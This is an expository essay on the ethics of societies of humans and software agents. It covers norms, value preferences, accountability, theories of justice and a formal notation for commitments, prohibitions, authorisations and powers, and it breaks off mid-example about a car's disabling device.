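# Ethics for societies of humans and software agents: norms, justice and how designs are evaluated

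## What a micro-society of humans and agents consists of

Research on multiagent systems is the branch of computer science that studies software agents that have to interact. An agent is a software system that acts on behalf of a person or an organisation, such as an app that decides when a phone should ring or the control system of a driverless car. Several researchers in the field treat the ethics of such agents as a question about the society in which the agents act, which they call a sociotechnical system. It consists of people and organisations, the agents that act for them, the resources they share, and the norms that govern what each party may expect of the others. These systems vary widely in size, and *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, 2016) includes both the global financial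 system and a neighbourhood power cooperative. A micro-society is a small sociotechnical system that somebody has designed.

### Three people and a location-sharing app

*Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) uses an everyday example. Frank, a high-school student, has a phone app called Gimli that acts as his agent and shares his location to keep him in touch with friends and family. He has promised his mother, Grace, that he will share his location with her when he is away from home. On a trip to New York, he meets his uncle Harold in Times Square. Harold values his privacy and forbids Frank to share Harold's location publicly, but while the two are together, a post about Frank's location also reveals Harold's. Gimli must choose whether to share Frank's location with everyone, with common friends, with the companions present, or with specific people.

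All three people are stakeholders, meaning they have an interest in how the system is specified or run. They are also principals because they make decisions in it, Frank by promising and Harold by forbidding. Many stakeholders are not principals. When a hospital transfers a patient, the nurse and the physician are principals but the patient generally is not, according to *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020). Similarly, a library has a stake in keeping its readers' phones silent, though it doesn't make or take the calls.

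Values are the broad goods that an action can promote or demote. Four of them matter to Gimli: pleasure, recognition, privacy and security. People rank these differently, and the same person ranks them differently from one situation to the next, so Ajmeri and colleagues write a value preference as a pair, a ranking together with the context in which it holds. When Frank travels to Yale for a mathematics Olympiad, two of his preferences are

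(pleasure ≻ privacy, Olympiad) and (recognition ≻ privacy, Olympiad),

where "≻" means "matters more than". The model lets a person hold two values equal but rules out cycles: within one context, nobody may rank pleasure over privacy, privacy over security and security over pleasure.

The context consists of the place, the people present and what they are doing. It changes when Harold walks up to Frank, even if Frank hasn't moved. Murukannaiah and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who is visually impaired. When Charlie travels, he prefers safety to privacy, so his agent takes pictures of his surroundings and shares them with his friends. But when he travels with Dave, a friend he trusts, the agent has no reason to give up any privacy and should not share the pictures.

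A norm is a standard of what one party may expect of another under some condition. Frank's promise creates a commitment to Grace that applies when he is away from home. Harold's demand creates a prohibition on Frank that Harold can invoke. Other norms widen what a party may do. *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* (Chopra and Singh, 2018) sketches a scheme for driverless cars in which a car's owner authorises the manufacturer to install software updates, and a regulatory agency has the power to make updates mandatory for the owner. Norms of all these types have a formal syntax, but the idea can be understood without it.

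The last part is the sanction, which Nardin and colleagues define more broadly than the everyday sense of a penalty. They use it for any reaction to the violation of a norm, or to compliance with it, whose main aim is to promote compliance, so thanks are a sanction as well as fines. In their example, three neighbours with solar panels, John, Joseph and Mary, pool their output because a broker pays $0.05 per kilowatt-hour to anyone who delivers at least 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month and $0.02 to anyone who delivers less. Mary neglects the servicing that the manufacturer recommends, her panel fails, and all three get the lower price. The norm does not determine in advance how John and Joseph react. They might ask her for compensation, trust her less next time, warn others about her, or just suggest regular servicing. They might also do nothing, since hardware failures are hard to foresee and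 Mary has a record of being conscientious. Harold also has a choice of reactions if Frank's phone gives him away. He can complain, or he can stop meeting his nephew in public places.

The norms leave Gimli with two options but don't determine which to choose. Sharing with everyone breaks Harold's prohibition. Sharing with companions informs only Harold, who already knows where he is, and breaks the commitment to Grace. Sharing with common friends keeps to the letter of both norms if Grace is among those friends, because Harold ruled out only public sharing. Sharing with Grace alone also satisfies both norms and protects Harold's privacy better, but gives Frank less pleasure and recognition. To choose between these two options, an agent needs the value preferences of the people affected. The procedure of Ajmeri and colleagues uses those preferences and selects sharing with Grace alone.

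### The social tier and the technical tier

Murukannaiah and colleagues divide a running system into two tiers. The social tier contains the principals, and the technical tier contains the agents and underlying resources such as databases, services, sensors and actuators. Norms regulate the interactions among principals, while agents communicate with one another. Agents link the tiers by representing principals and by taking actions that affect them. An agent can also affect principals it does not represent. For example, Gimli represents Frank, but its actions in Times Square affect Harold at least as much.

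The system consists only of the interactions among principals, agents and resources. No central program runs it, so each agent needs its own model of it. Gimli needs a model of its user, Frank, that includes his goals, beliefs and value preferences, and his attitude to other people's preferences. It must also represent the technical context and the actions available to it, along with the social norms in force and the sanctions that may follow.

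Before the system runs, its designers identify the stakeholders, elicit their goals and value preferences, and turn these into a specification, along with assumptions about the operating environment and metrics for judging the result. The specification includes a technical architecture and a social architecture. The technical architecture lists capabilities, meaning the actions that participants can perform on the resources, such as Gimli's four sharing options. The social architecture lists the roles that principals can take and the norms that hold between them. A designer who wants to protect people like Harold can change either one. Deleting the option to share with everyone would stop Frank's phone from doing so. The designer could instead add a norm that users must respect a companion's wishes, which others may then expect Frank to follow.

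### Ethical postures

Value preferences conflict, so there has to be a way to weigh them. Murukannaiah and colleagues call this an ethical posture, and they distinguish an agent's posture from a system's.

An individual ethical posture describes how an agent responds to the value preferences of a principal whom its actions affect. Gimli might consult only Frank's preferences, or it might also accommodate Harold's, in line with the common intuition that an ethical decision considers other people. A more elaborate posture is inequity aversion, an idea from economics. An agent of this type keeps a tally on its user's behalf, which Murukannaiah and colleagues call guilt, and adds to it whenever it acts against another principal's value preferences. Before taking a dubious action, the agent counts the expected increase in guilt as a reason against it.

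A systemic ethical posture describes how designers specify the whole system in light of its stakeholders' value preferences. Designers with a utilitarian posture maximise total welfare, however unevenly it is distributed. Those with an egalitarian posture minimise differences in how well the system satisfies each stakeholder's preferences. Some invented figures show how the two postures can lead to different choices. Suppose Gimli's designers are choosing between a rule that lets users post freely and one that gives companions a veto. Grace learns where her son is under either rule, so the comparison leaves her out.

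| Rule | Worth to Frank | Worth to Harold | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users post freely | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Companions have a veto | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Utilitarian designers let users post freely because that rule gives the higher total, while egalitarian designers adopt the veto because it leaves smaller gaps between people. Both choices rest on the strong assumption that a single number can capture how well a rule serves a person, and that Frank's and Harold's numbers are on the same scale. Murukannaiah and colleagues themselves warn that value preferences do not in general behave like the expected utilities of game theory.

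Postures at the two levels can differ in practice. Frank may care only about his own enjoyment while using an app whose rules are egalitarian. People who join a system later may rank values differently from the stakeholders who specified it. When an agent in such a system makes a decision, it should reconcile at least its user's posture, the postures of the other principals concerned and the posture built into the system.

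### Prescriptive and descriptive norms

"Norm" has two meanings, which causes trouble in this literature. A prescriptive norm states what somebody ought to do, while a descriptive norm is what the members of a society usually do. Chopra and Singh point out that driving schools teach prescriptive norms, such as not using a phone at the wheel. An observer can find the descriptive norm on a particular road by counting how many drivers use their phones. If most of them are texting, then texting is the descriptive norm on that road, but the prescriptive norm hasn't changed.

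Chopra and Singh use "norm" on its own to mean a prescriptive norm, and treat descriptive norms as a summary of recorded events over a limited period. Stakeholders who notice a useful habit can adopt it as a prescriptive norm, and they may revise one that everybody ignores.

In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, as summarized in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), a person follows a social norm because they expect both that enough others follow it and that others think people should follow it and may sanction those who do not. A shared habit that nobody would mind seeing broken fails the second condition. An experiment that only counts how many agents behave alike therefore measures a descriptive norm, without showing that any agent expects anything of another.

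### Regulation and regimentation

A designer can implement a prescriptive norm in two ways. Regulation states the norm and leaves compliance to the agents, while regimentation makes violation technically impossible. Some norms allow only regulation. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, mention the rule that borrowers return library books within two weeks, which no mechanism in the library can force them to do. A speed limit could be regimented, because an engineer could build a car that cannot exceed it. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions, gives the standard objection that a driver in an emergency may need to go faster.

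Many writers contrast regimentation with "enforcement", meaning the detection and sanctioning of violations. Enforcement is therefore regulation plus a reaction to violations. Grossi and colleagues report the usual view that regimentation makes a system more predictable but less flexible and efficient. They add that policy makers often favour regimentation, while most people prefer enforcement, at least where the legal system is reliable. They offer no survey to support this, and they say that researchers rarely study such assumptions formally.

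*Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* (Singh, 2013) illustrates the benefit of regulation with an imagined ocean observatory whose members share instruments and agree to limits on publishing joint results. A researcher finds a severe algae bloom beneath the surface of Chesapeake Bay and reports it to the press without permission. The report breaks a norm, but the observatory's sanctioning process absolves the researcher because public health was at risk. Software that blocked every unauthorised release would have prevented the researcher from reporting the bloom.

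Real systems mix the two. In Chopra and Singh's scheme for driverless cars, the manufacturer commits to fitting a device that safely disables a car that has operated for more than an hour without a certificate of roadworthiness. The owner has the power to override the device by declaring an emergency. Ajmeri and colleagues leave Gimli unregimented, so that it can break a norm when norms conflict with each other or with what its users value.

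### Where the term comes from

The term "sociotechnical" comes from research on coal mining. Trist (1981) recalls in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations was studying British industry in 1949 when Ken Bamforth, a former miner on its staff, reported on the Haighmoor seam in South Yorkshire. Although the work there was mechanised, small groups of miners swapped roles and shifts and largely supervised themselves, with high output and little absenteeism. Trist concluded that equipment and work organisation had to fit each other, and in 1950 he proposed viewing workplaces as socio-technical systems rather than only as social systems.

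Computer scientists came to the subject through institutions. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes an electronic institution as a machine-readable specification of roles and norms, with software that admits agents and applies sanctions. *Institutional AI* (2026) names two of the tools, ISLANDER for drawing up the rules and AMELI for enforcing them while the agents run. Work on normative multiagent systems put more weight on choice, and a 2005 workshop defined such a system partly by the agents' ability to decide whether to follow its norms. In 2013 Singh brought the older term "socio-technical" into this tradition, for systems that several stakeholders govern among themselves, and in a 2015 abstract he called such a system a "microsociety". This changed the term's meaning, because in the agent literature norms define the system.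 Trist's colleague Fred Emery had wanted to keep the term for organisations that depend directly on their material equipment for what they produce, and to exclude those whose main business is to maintain or change values and norms.

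## The argument for judging the society before the single agent

If norms define a sociotechnical system, people can judge whether the system itself is ethical as well as whether each agent in it behaves well. Chopra and Singh hold that the system should be judged first, because whether an agent acts ethically depends on whether the system around it is ethical. They call the study of one agent's choices "ethics in the small" and their own approach "ethics in the large".

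### From dilemmas to norms

Chopra and Singh begin their argument with moral dilemmas, which are common in research on machine ethics. In the best known, the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody does something that saves them but kills one other person. These dilemmas are designed to offer no good options, so an agent can only pick the least bad, and philosophers have not agreed on a principle for picking it. Some researchers have proposed asking the public how driverless cars should choose. Chopra and Singh dismiss such studies as little more than "parlor games". People's answers to trolley questions also may not predict what they would do.

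The practical argument for judging the society first is that an agent with the right answer to every trolley problem would still be unable to determine whether to let a phone ring in a library. This is a stronger argument than disagreement among philosophers, which proves little by itself because stakeholders disagree about norms too.

A designer who tries to cover all cases with a general maxim may give an agent a rule it can't apply. Chopra and Singh criticize a maxim from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that permits any action that does no harm to humans. To apply it, an agent with limited time and computing power would need a definition of harm and a forecast of everything that might follow from each option. Gimli can't work out whether Harold will lose a job in five years because of a post from Times Square. This objection applies only to broad maxims,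 since an agent with a handful of plans and a short ranked list of harms can compute an answer.

Norms are much less demanding for an agent to apply. Gimli can check whether a post would be public and whether Harold has forbidden it. Chopra and Singh therefore treat the norms of a system as its ethics for all practical purposes. A principal who takes on a role in the system attends first to that role's norms. The norms should be clear enough that the parties don't argue about whether somebody has broken one. An agent may take part in several systems at once, and the same action can comply with one system's norms but violate another's. Anyone judging the action therefore has to specify the system.

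The last premise concerns where dilemmas come from. In Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, Jean Valjean steals a loaf of bread to feed his sister's family. He faces a dilemma if stealing and letting the family starve when he could prevent it are both wrong. Chopra and Singh fault the French society of the novel for putting him in that position, and they decline to judge Valjean himself.

The inference works for Valjean because other arrangements, such as poor relief, could have spared him the choice, but it doesn't work for every dilemma. A doctor may have two dying patients and one dose of a drug because the supply chain is badly run, or because of a storm that nobody could have planned for. A dilemma is therefore a reason to inspect the system, but finding the system at fault requires showing that a feasible change would have prevented the dilemma. Valjean also still has to decide what to do,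 because the family is hungry now and reform will come too late to feed them.

### Definition 1

To judge a system, Chopra and Singh need a test. Let S be a system, t a time and V a set of values. Their Definition 1 counts S as ethical at t, from the standpoint of V, exactly when the outcomes of S at t align with V:

ethical(S, t, V) ⇔ outcomes(S, t) align with V.

"Outcomes" means the state of the system, as represented by the events that have occurred in it.

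Whether a system passes the test depends on its outcomes, not on compliance with norms, so it can fail even when everyone complies. Suppose a car manufacturer listens to passengers' conversations and uses them to target advertisements. Even if no norm forbids this, the outcome conflicts with the passengers' privacy. A system can also pass when people ignore a pointless norm. Norms still matter because they guide agents towards good outcomes.

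The verdict can change with t, since a system that passes today may fail next year if its values shift or its outcomes drift and nobody corrects the norms. It can also change with V, which may be the system's own values or those of another system. Two systems can each be ethical by their own standards and unethical by the other's. Chopra and Singh give the example of a healthcare system that leaves people uninsured because of pre-existing conditions. A critic may share the system's values but think that its norms serve them badly, in which case better norms would be enough. If the critic holds different values, the dispute is about the values themselves.

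Definition 1 leaves "align" undefined. Both rules considered for Gimli, free posting and a veto for companions, serve pleasure and privacy to some degree, but the definition does not specify how much is enough or whose gain can justify whose loss. An ethical posture has to settle both questions. Similarly, the verdict on Valjean's society follows only if V includes the survival of the poor. The same outcomes might align well with the values of a governing class that put property first.

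The definition applies to events that have already happened, so using it doesn't require the endless forecasting that makes broad maxims unworkable. Designers still have to guess what their norms will cause, and they will sometimes be wrong.

### Governance and the mortgage case

Chopra and Singh describe governance as stakeholders' continuing effort to keep a system's norms in line with their values, through design, enactment and adaptation. In design, the stakeholders ask whether the proposed norms satisfy everybody's values and whether they have identified everybody with a stake. In enactment, they check whether the principals behaved as expected, for instance whether a car's owner took it for inspection and the garage installed the updates. In adaptation, they use what they have learned to revise the norms. If one model of driverless car handles an unforeseen situation better than others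 because of its control algorithm, the stakeholders can write the relevant features of that algorithm into the safety standards. They may also find that a norm constrains too little, that it deters useful conduct, or that the system needs more resources.

Chopra and Singh adapt an imagined mortgage case from Bostrom and Yudkowsky to show how these parts fit together. A lender, Finn, uses an algorithm, Algo, to approve applications. Algo uses no criterion related to race, but over time it approves more white applicants and rejects more black ones, including some who deserve a loan. One of them sues. The regulator, HUD, calls Finn to account but absolves it after finding that it broke no fair-lending norm, did not foresee the result and was not negligent.

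An inquiry limited to individual wrongdoing would end there. Because fair lending is among the values, the system can fail under Definition 1 even though nobody in it has done anything wrong. HUD may then propose closing the loophole in the non-discrimination norms and adding a norm that commits lenders to monitor their outcomes and report every quarter. Once the norms change, Finn has to modify Algo or risk breaking them. If HUD is still unsure about the outcome, it may propose only the monitoring. If it decides the outcome is acceptable, Finn can carry on as before.

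The case shows how a judgement about a system can lead to action when a judgement about the lender would not. It also assumes a regulator that investigates, cares about the disparity and can get the norms changed. The new norms apply only to future lending, so they do not help applicants whom Algo has already turned away.

### Accountability

Finn was accountable throughout the investigation, although it turned out to be blameless. Accountability here means that one party is entitled to expect certain conduct from another and to call on it to explain itself. A principal has to answer for the mechanisms it uses, so Finn can't refer HUD to Algo.

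Chopra and Singh argue that traceability, the ability to establish who did what, is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability, though computer scientists have often equated the two. A patient may hold a hospital accountable for a leak of private records even if nobody can trace the attacker. If Alice gets Bob to commit a violation for her, she remains accountable for it, but even a perfect log of her own actions would not show it.

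Others have modelled accountability as a penalty, a loss for failing to act as expected. Suppose a hospital prohibits a nurse, Don, from giving a patient a controlled drug without a physician's prescription, and docks his bonus if he does. On the penalty model, the norm becomes "get a prescription or lose the bonus", and once Don has lost the bonus he owes nobody an explanation. Now suppose the patient is flat-lining, and Don knows that nobody will punish him for giving the drug without a prescription. The expected penalty is zero, but he still has to explain what he did, and his colleagues may then praise him for saving a life. Because a sanction comes after the explanation and can be either praise or punishment, accountability can't consist of sanctions.

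These are good reasons for keeping the concepts apart. But in practice, a hospital can ignore the standing of a patient who has no access to records and no means of sanctioning it. Murukannaiah and colleagues accept this, and propose representing accountability directly in norms and supporting tracing and sanctions where appropriate.

### What the single agent still has to decide

Other researchers start with the agent and try to prove things about its choices. In *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues give an agent a set of ethical requirements ranked by importance and a procedure for choosing among its plans. They then use formal verification, a mathematical check of a program's possible behaviour, to show that the agent always picks the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs.

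This work covers a case that Chopra and Singh leave open, in which every plan is bad. An agent with a ranking can still act, and its designers can check its choice before anyone gets hurt. But the proof does not test the ranking itself, so an agent with a repugnant ranking would also pass. Murukannaiah and colleagues distinguish following an ethical directive incorrectly from following an unethical one correctly. Verifying the agent guards against the first failure, but the second calls for social and technical controls outside the agent.

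An agent also needs some rule of its own where the norms give no usable answer. The norms may not cover the case, as with the manufacturer that listens to its passengers. They may conflict, so Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Macro Ethics for Governing Equitable Sociotechnical Systems*, want agents to reason with normative ethical principles as well, even though they too approach ethics through the governance of whole systems. Or the norms may require something harmful. *Follow the Norm* (2026) treats compliance and harm as independent dimensions. For example, an agent that rigidly follows a norm of honesty may disclose somebody's private information, and one that breaks a norm of loyalty to report fraud may do good.

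Chopra and Singh offer a way to correct bad norms. Agents can break a norm but must explain themselves afterwards, and if the violation served the underlying values, the stakeholders can turn it into a new norm. But an agent that consulted only the norms would never commit such a violation. It needs some other reason to deviate, such as its user's value preferences or an individual ethical posture. Their account of how norms improve therefore depends on agents that can do some ethics in the small. Evaluation may well start with the system, but agents still need to reason about more than its norms.

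### Allied arguments from roles and local norms

Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act according to human values, has reached similar conclusions. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a system should meet the normative standards appropriate to its social role, rather than satisfy preferences, which is how many researchers in the field treat values. For example, driverless cars should follow the rules of the road, and a good assistant should serve its user without harming other people. They also argue that everyone with a stake should negotiate these standards.

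Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim that existing methods already teach models a standard for assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model on people's comparisons of its outputs. These people usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, and seldom report what they would want as users. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also see practical advantages in negotiated norms. An agent can learn a limited set of constraints more easily than the preferences of a whole population, and the scheme doesn't depend on one unusually benevolent developer.

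Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, argue that a society does not need a shared objective, and that norms, courts and legislatures hold it together while its members go on disagreeing. In their view, the standards for an AI system depend on the community that uses it, so a comedy-writing assistant and a customer-service agent should behave differently. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, oppose what they call an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people would agree on a single ethics under ideal conditions. They propose designing for lasting disagreement by grounding systems in context, letting communities customise them, adapting them continually and dividing authority among several centres.

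*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) presents the most explicit society-first theory in this group, and the theory is descriptive. It holds that a person decides by completing a pattern learned from their culture, in effect by asking what someone like them does in such a situation. An individual-first theory starts with people whose preferences are taken as given and derives norms from their choices. If the society-first theory is right, nobody can understand the individual without the society. It does not follow that anyone should judge the society first, because a theory of how people come to act does not settle how they ought to act.

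Norms also change after developers have collected their training data. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes preference-based training as optimisation against a static snapshot, and *Reading the Room* (2026) proposes aligning systems with norms that a community currently adopts and enforces. Both papers address problems familiar from Chopra and Singh's idea of adaptation. But a system that learns current norms by watching people may also copy behaviour that no norm calls for. *Reading the Room* reports that language models show a marked tendency towards this over-imitation.

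### Relative values and unjust norms

Definition 1 makes every verdict relative to V. A slaveholding society whose outcomes suit the slaveholders passes the test if the slaveholders supply the values. Chopra and Singh see this relativity as an advantage because it lets critics examine one system by the standards of another and leaves room for ethics to change, as norms on slavery, women's rights and gay rights have changed greatly over two centuries. But calling those changes improvements requires a standard that the definition does not contain.

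The best reply is that a society can set limits without first finding a standard on which everybody would converge. Leibo and colleagues (2025) deny that their position means "anything goes". Pluralistic societies rely on widely held procedural norms and on condemning extreme acts such as war crimes. Both the norms and the condemnation can be defended as ways to protect coexistence, without claiming that they are timeless truths. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper, goes further and argues that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often lead societies into dysfunction, so AI needs minimum standards of honesty, accuracy and competence. The paper bases these standards on what people aspire to when they reflect, which is itself a choice of V.

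Both positions restrict V from outside Definition 1, which seems unavoidable. The definition is a template for an evaluation, and whoever fills it in has to state the values and defend them. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a review of 281 papers, makes the compatible recommendation that researchers should state their normative assumptions and limit their claims to the populations they represent.

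Another objection is that the existence of a norm does not by itself create a duty to follow it. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that statements about what is the case do not by themselves imply anything about what ought to be. Leibo and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that "appropriate" does not mean "morally good", again using slavery as the example. They also cite research showing that women volunteer for unrewarding tasks at work, are asked to do them and agree to do them more often than men. An agent that learned the norms of such an office by observation might keep asking women to take the minutes.

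Chopra and Singh can answer part of this. Their norms are prescriptive, so a mere habit has no authority until stakeholders adopt it. But that stakeholders adopted something is also just a fact, and a moral premise is still needed to get from that fact to an obligation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a possible premise. In their contractualist view, standards get their force from fair and impartial agreement, on grounds that no stakeholder could reasonably reject. They concede that many actual norms are oppressive and shape people's preferences against their own interests. An existing norm would then bind an agent only if stakeholders could agree to it on those terms, which is a substantive moral claim that needs its own defence.

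### People and context outside the model

An agreement can't be fair to people who have no part in it. Chopra and Singh require designers to ask whether they have identified and engaged all potential stakeholders, but consulting stakeholders doesn't give them a vote. In the mortgage case, the applicants enter the process only when one of them can bring a lawsuit. A system can also be stable without everyone accepting it. Leibo and colleagues note that stability can come from coercion, inertia, or powerful people who uphold an arrangement because they benefit from it.

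If most of the people who label training data fail to notice antisemitic tropes, a majority vote among them will produce a harmful system. To give weaker stakeholders more weight, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest selecting people whom the harm affects most directly, or giving some groups a veto, such as copyright holders when a model might copy their work. Where real negotiation is impossible, they would use the norms that people would agree to if they could negotiate. This helps those who are absent, but somebody has to work out what they would have agreed to, and that may well be the developer whose power caused the concern. Hypothetical agreement protects people best when they can later dispute what others assumed on their behalf.

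Formalisation can exclude context as well as people. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes several traps that computer scientists can fall into when they abstract a technical problem from its social setting. In the framing trap, researchers model the algorithm but leave out the system in which people use it. In the formalism trap, they replace a contested concept such as fairness with a mathematical definition that can't capture its full meaning.

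Chopra and Singh's approach handles the framing trap well because their model includes HUD, the fair-lending norms and the quarterly reports, which a study of Algo alone would leave out. It is more exposed to the formalism trap because it calls for clear, even objectively evaluable norms, and many norms aren't like that. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. People can recognise violations of an implicit norm without being able to state it.

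Accountability is the best reply here. If a violation leads to a request for an explanation, the explanation can bring in circumstances that the written norm omitted, as when Don describes the emergency. The formal model determines when an explanation is requested, and people judge it. This works only for conduct that triggers a request. If a system has no written norm about distance, an agent that stands too close to people may never have to explain itself.

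### Where justice applies

Political philosophers have a related dispute about whether principles of justice apply only to institutions or also to what individuals do within them. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls applied his principles to the "basic structure" of society. He meant how major institutions, including the constitution, property, the economy and the family, fit together and distribute rights, duties and the benefits of cooperation. In his view, people within just institutions are relatively free to pursue their own aims.

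Gabriel (2022) extends this view to AI in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the basic structure is a composite of sociotechnical systems and that AI now shapes several of them. Courts use risk scores in bail and parole decisions, welfare agencies use algorithms to determine eligibility, and lenders use them to grant credit. These systems meet two of Rawls's grounds for applying principles of justice. They profoundly affect people's life chances, and they influence whether many separate transactions gradually add up to inequalities that undermine equal citizenship. Credit scoring illustrates the second ground, because a lender that labels someone a risk charges them more, which makes them more likely to default.

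In these settings, Gabriel's argument specifies the V that Definition 1 leaves open. Rawls meant his principles to be acceptable to people who disagree about what a good life is, so they don't just repeat one group's values. Under these principles, a lender such as Finn can't justify an algorithm by private goals alone. Gabriel wants those who develop or deploy such a system to test it beforehand, explain its performance in non-technical language, justify it publicly and ask whether another design would do more for the worst-off.

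The argument is less useful for judging an app like Gimli, which is some way outside the major institutions. Gabriel admits that the case for extending the principles to a wider range of systems is inconclusive. He holds that any public deployment must still be compatible with justice, and that developers plausibly have a duty to support just institutions and not subvert them.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen attacked the restriction to institutions in "Where the Action Is" (1997). Rawls singles out the basic structure because its effects are profound, but the everyday choices people make within the rules, in families and at work, also have profound effects. If Rawls's defenders narrow the basic structure to institutions backed by legal coercion, they exclude those choices but lose the reason for singling it out.

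Cohen's main example was pay. In an invented version, a surgeon and a porter earn 50 each. The surgeon will work extra hours only if paid 90 in total, and taxes on the extra output would raise the porter's income to 55. Rawls's principle allows this inequality because the porter does better than under equal pay. Cohen would reply that the surgeon could do the same work and share the combined income of 145 equally, leaving each with 72.5. Unless the extra hours are a special burden, the inequality is necessary only because the surgeon insists on it. Cohen allowed people some room for self-interest, but he thought a just society needs an egalitarian ethos as well as just rules.

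*Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) makes the same complaint about computer science researchers who borrow Rawls's principles. It argues that those principles were made for institutions, while the researchers' concerns call for principles that govern individual actions. It adds that Rawls was describing an ideal society and did not intend his theory to regulate present conditions.

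Suppose the surgeon's agent negotiates the pay, holds out for 90 and follows every norm. A Rawlsian would examine the tax and employment rules, while a follower of Cohen would also examine how the agent bargains, which is part of its individual ethical posture. A Rawlsian can object that nobody can tell whether a surgeon's reluctance comes from greed or exhaustion, so a public standard of justice should not depend on it. This objection is somewhat weaker for software, because an auditor can read the agent's bargaining rule when designers have written it explicitly.

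## Norms written as formal rules, and what can be proved about them

An auditor can read an agent's bargaining rule, or the norms of a whole system, only if somebody has written them down precisely. The norm "Cars must be roadworthy" does not specify who may demand this of whom, from what moment, or when somebody has broken the rule. In 2013, Singh proposed a notation that lets a program compute the answers to such questions.

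### The parts of a norm

In this notation every norm has the form

type(subject, object, context, antecedent, consequent).

The subject of a norm is the party it focuses on, and the object is the other party. The context is the organisation in which the norm holds. The antecedent is the condition that brings the norm into force, and the consequent is the action or result that the norm concerns. An unconditional norm has "true" as its antecedent. Singh (2025) calls the subject the "expectee" and the object the "expecter" in his lecture slides, *Social Computing and Decentralized AI*, which makes it plainer that a norm is one party's expectation of another.

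Chopra and Singh's driverless-car scheme contains four types of norms. The table below leaves out the context, which is the transport system in every row.

| Type | Subject | Object | Antecedent | Consequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | manufacturer | owner | the regulator has made an update mandatory | the manufacturer installs the update |
| Prohibition | owner | regulator | the car has no certificate of roadworthiness | the owner operates the car |
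| Authorisation | manufacturer | owner | the update improves safety or performance | the manufacturer installs the update |
| Power | owner | regulator | the disabling device has stopped the car | the device releases the car |

The subject of a commitment undertakes to bring about the consequent once the antecedent holds. The subject of a prohibition must not bring about the consequent while the antecedent holds. An authorisation permits the consequent only if the antecedent holds. A power works by declaration. For example, when the antecedent holds, the owner only has to declare an emergency and the device releases the car.

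Powers and authorisations are easy to confuse because both give the subject an option. Singh distinguishes them with the example of a system administrator who has the power to admit people to the ocean observatory by creating accounts, but is not authorised to do so without the membership department's approval. If the administrator creates an account without approval, the account still works and its holder is a member until the observatory revokes it. The observatory may later do so and punish the administrator.

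Singh's 2013 version has a fifth type, the sanction, in which the object may punish the subject if the antecedent holds. For example, the owner of a scientific instrument may give a poor rating to a borrower who tampers with its firmware.

### From activation to violation

Suppose Nora buys a driverless car. As its owner, she acquires the norms attached to that role, including the manufacturer's commitment to install mandatory updates. The commitment is active but conditional, since the regulator has not yet required any updates. When the regulator makes a brake update mandatory on 1 March, the antecedent becomes true and the commitment comes into force.

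If the manufacturer installs the update, it satisfies the commitment. It can instead delegate the job to a garage, which suspends its own commitment until the garage does the work or fails to. If the garage fails, the manufacturer's commitment resumes. Nora can release the manufacturer if she doesn't care about the update. The manufacturer can also cancel the commitment, but that risks a violation.

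Whether a norm counts as satisfied, violated or neither when it ends depends on its type and on which of its two conditions are true at that point. A dash in the table means neither.

| Antecedent | Consequent | Commitment | Authorisation | Prohibition | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | – | – | – | – |
| false | true | satisfied | violated | – | – |
| true | false | violated | – | satisfied | violated |
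| true | true | satisfied | satisfied | violated | satisfied |

An update that only adds advertising falls in the second row of the authorisation column. Installing it is a violation because Nora authorised updates that improve safety or performance, and this one does neither. The entry for a failed power covers cases where Nora declares an emergency and the car stays where it is.

A sanction can be satisfied but never violated, because the party entitled to punish may decide not to. Designers who want a consequence to be certain need a commitment. Singh allows one norm to refer to the state of another, so an organisation can commit to compensating a member whenever a second member violates a commitment to the first.

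Writing norms out in this way exposes gaps. A commitment becomes violated only when somebody ends it or its time runs out. The manufacturer's commitment in Chopra and Singh's sketch has no deadline, so the manufacturer could put off the brake update for years without the commitment counting as violated. Singh's own example avoids this by requiring a researcher who borrows an instrument to return it within an hour of being asked.

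Each agent keeps its own record of the norms that involve its principal and updates the record as messages come in. In Singh's design, an agent's decision-making component proposes actions, and a "normative filter" checks them before the agent sends anything. The filter also has to work out the consequences of an action, because one that looks harmless may create a norm that nobody authorised. For instance, a laboratory should not commit one of its researchers to rebooting another person's instrument without that person's permission.

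### A disabling device and an emergency trip

Nora's certificate expired yesterday. She is driving a friend to a hospital 80 minutes away when the friend develops chest pains. After an hour, the disabling device that regiments the rule stops the car, as it would on a leisure trip, and Nora declares an emergency to override it.

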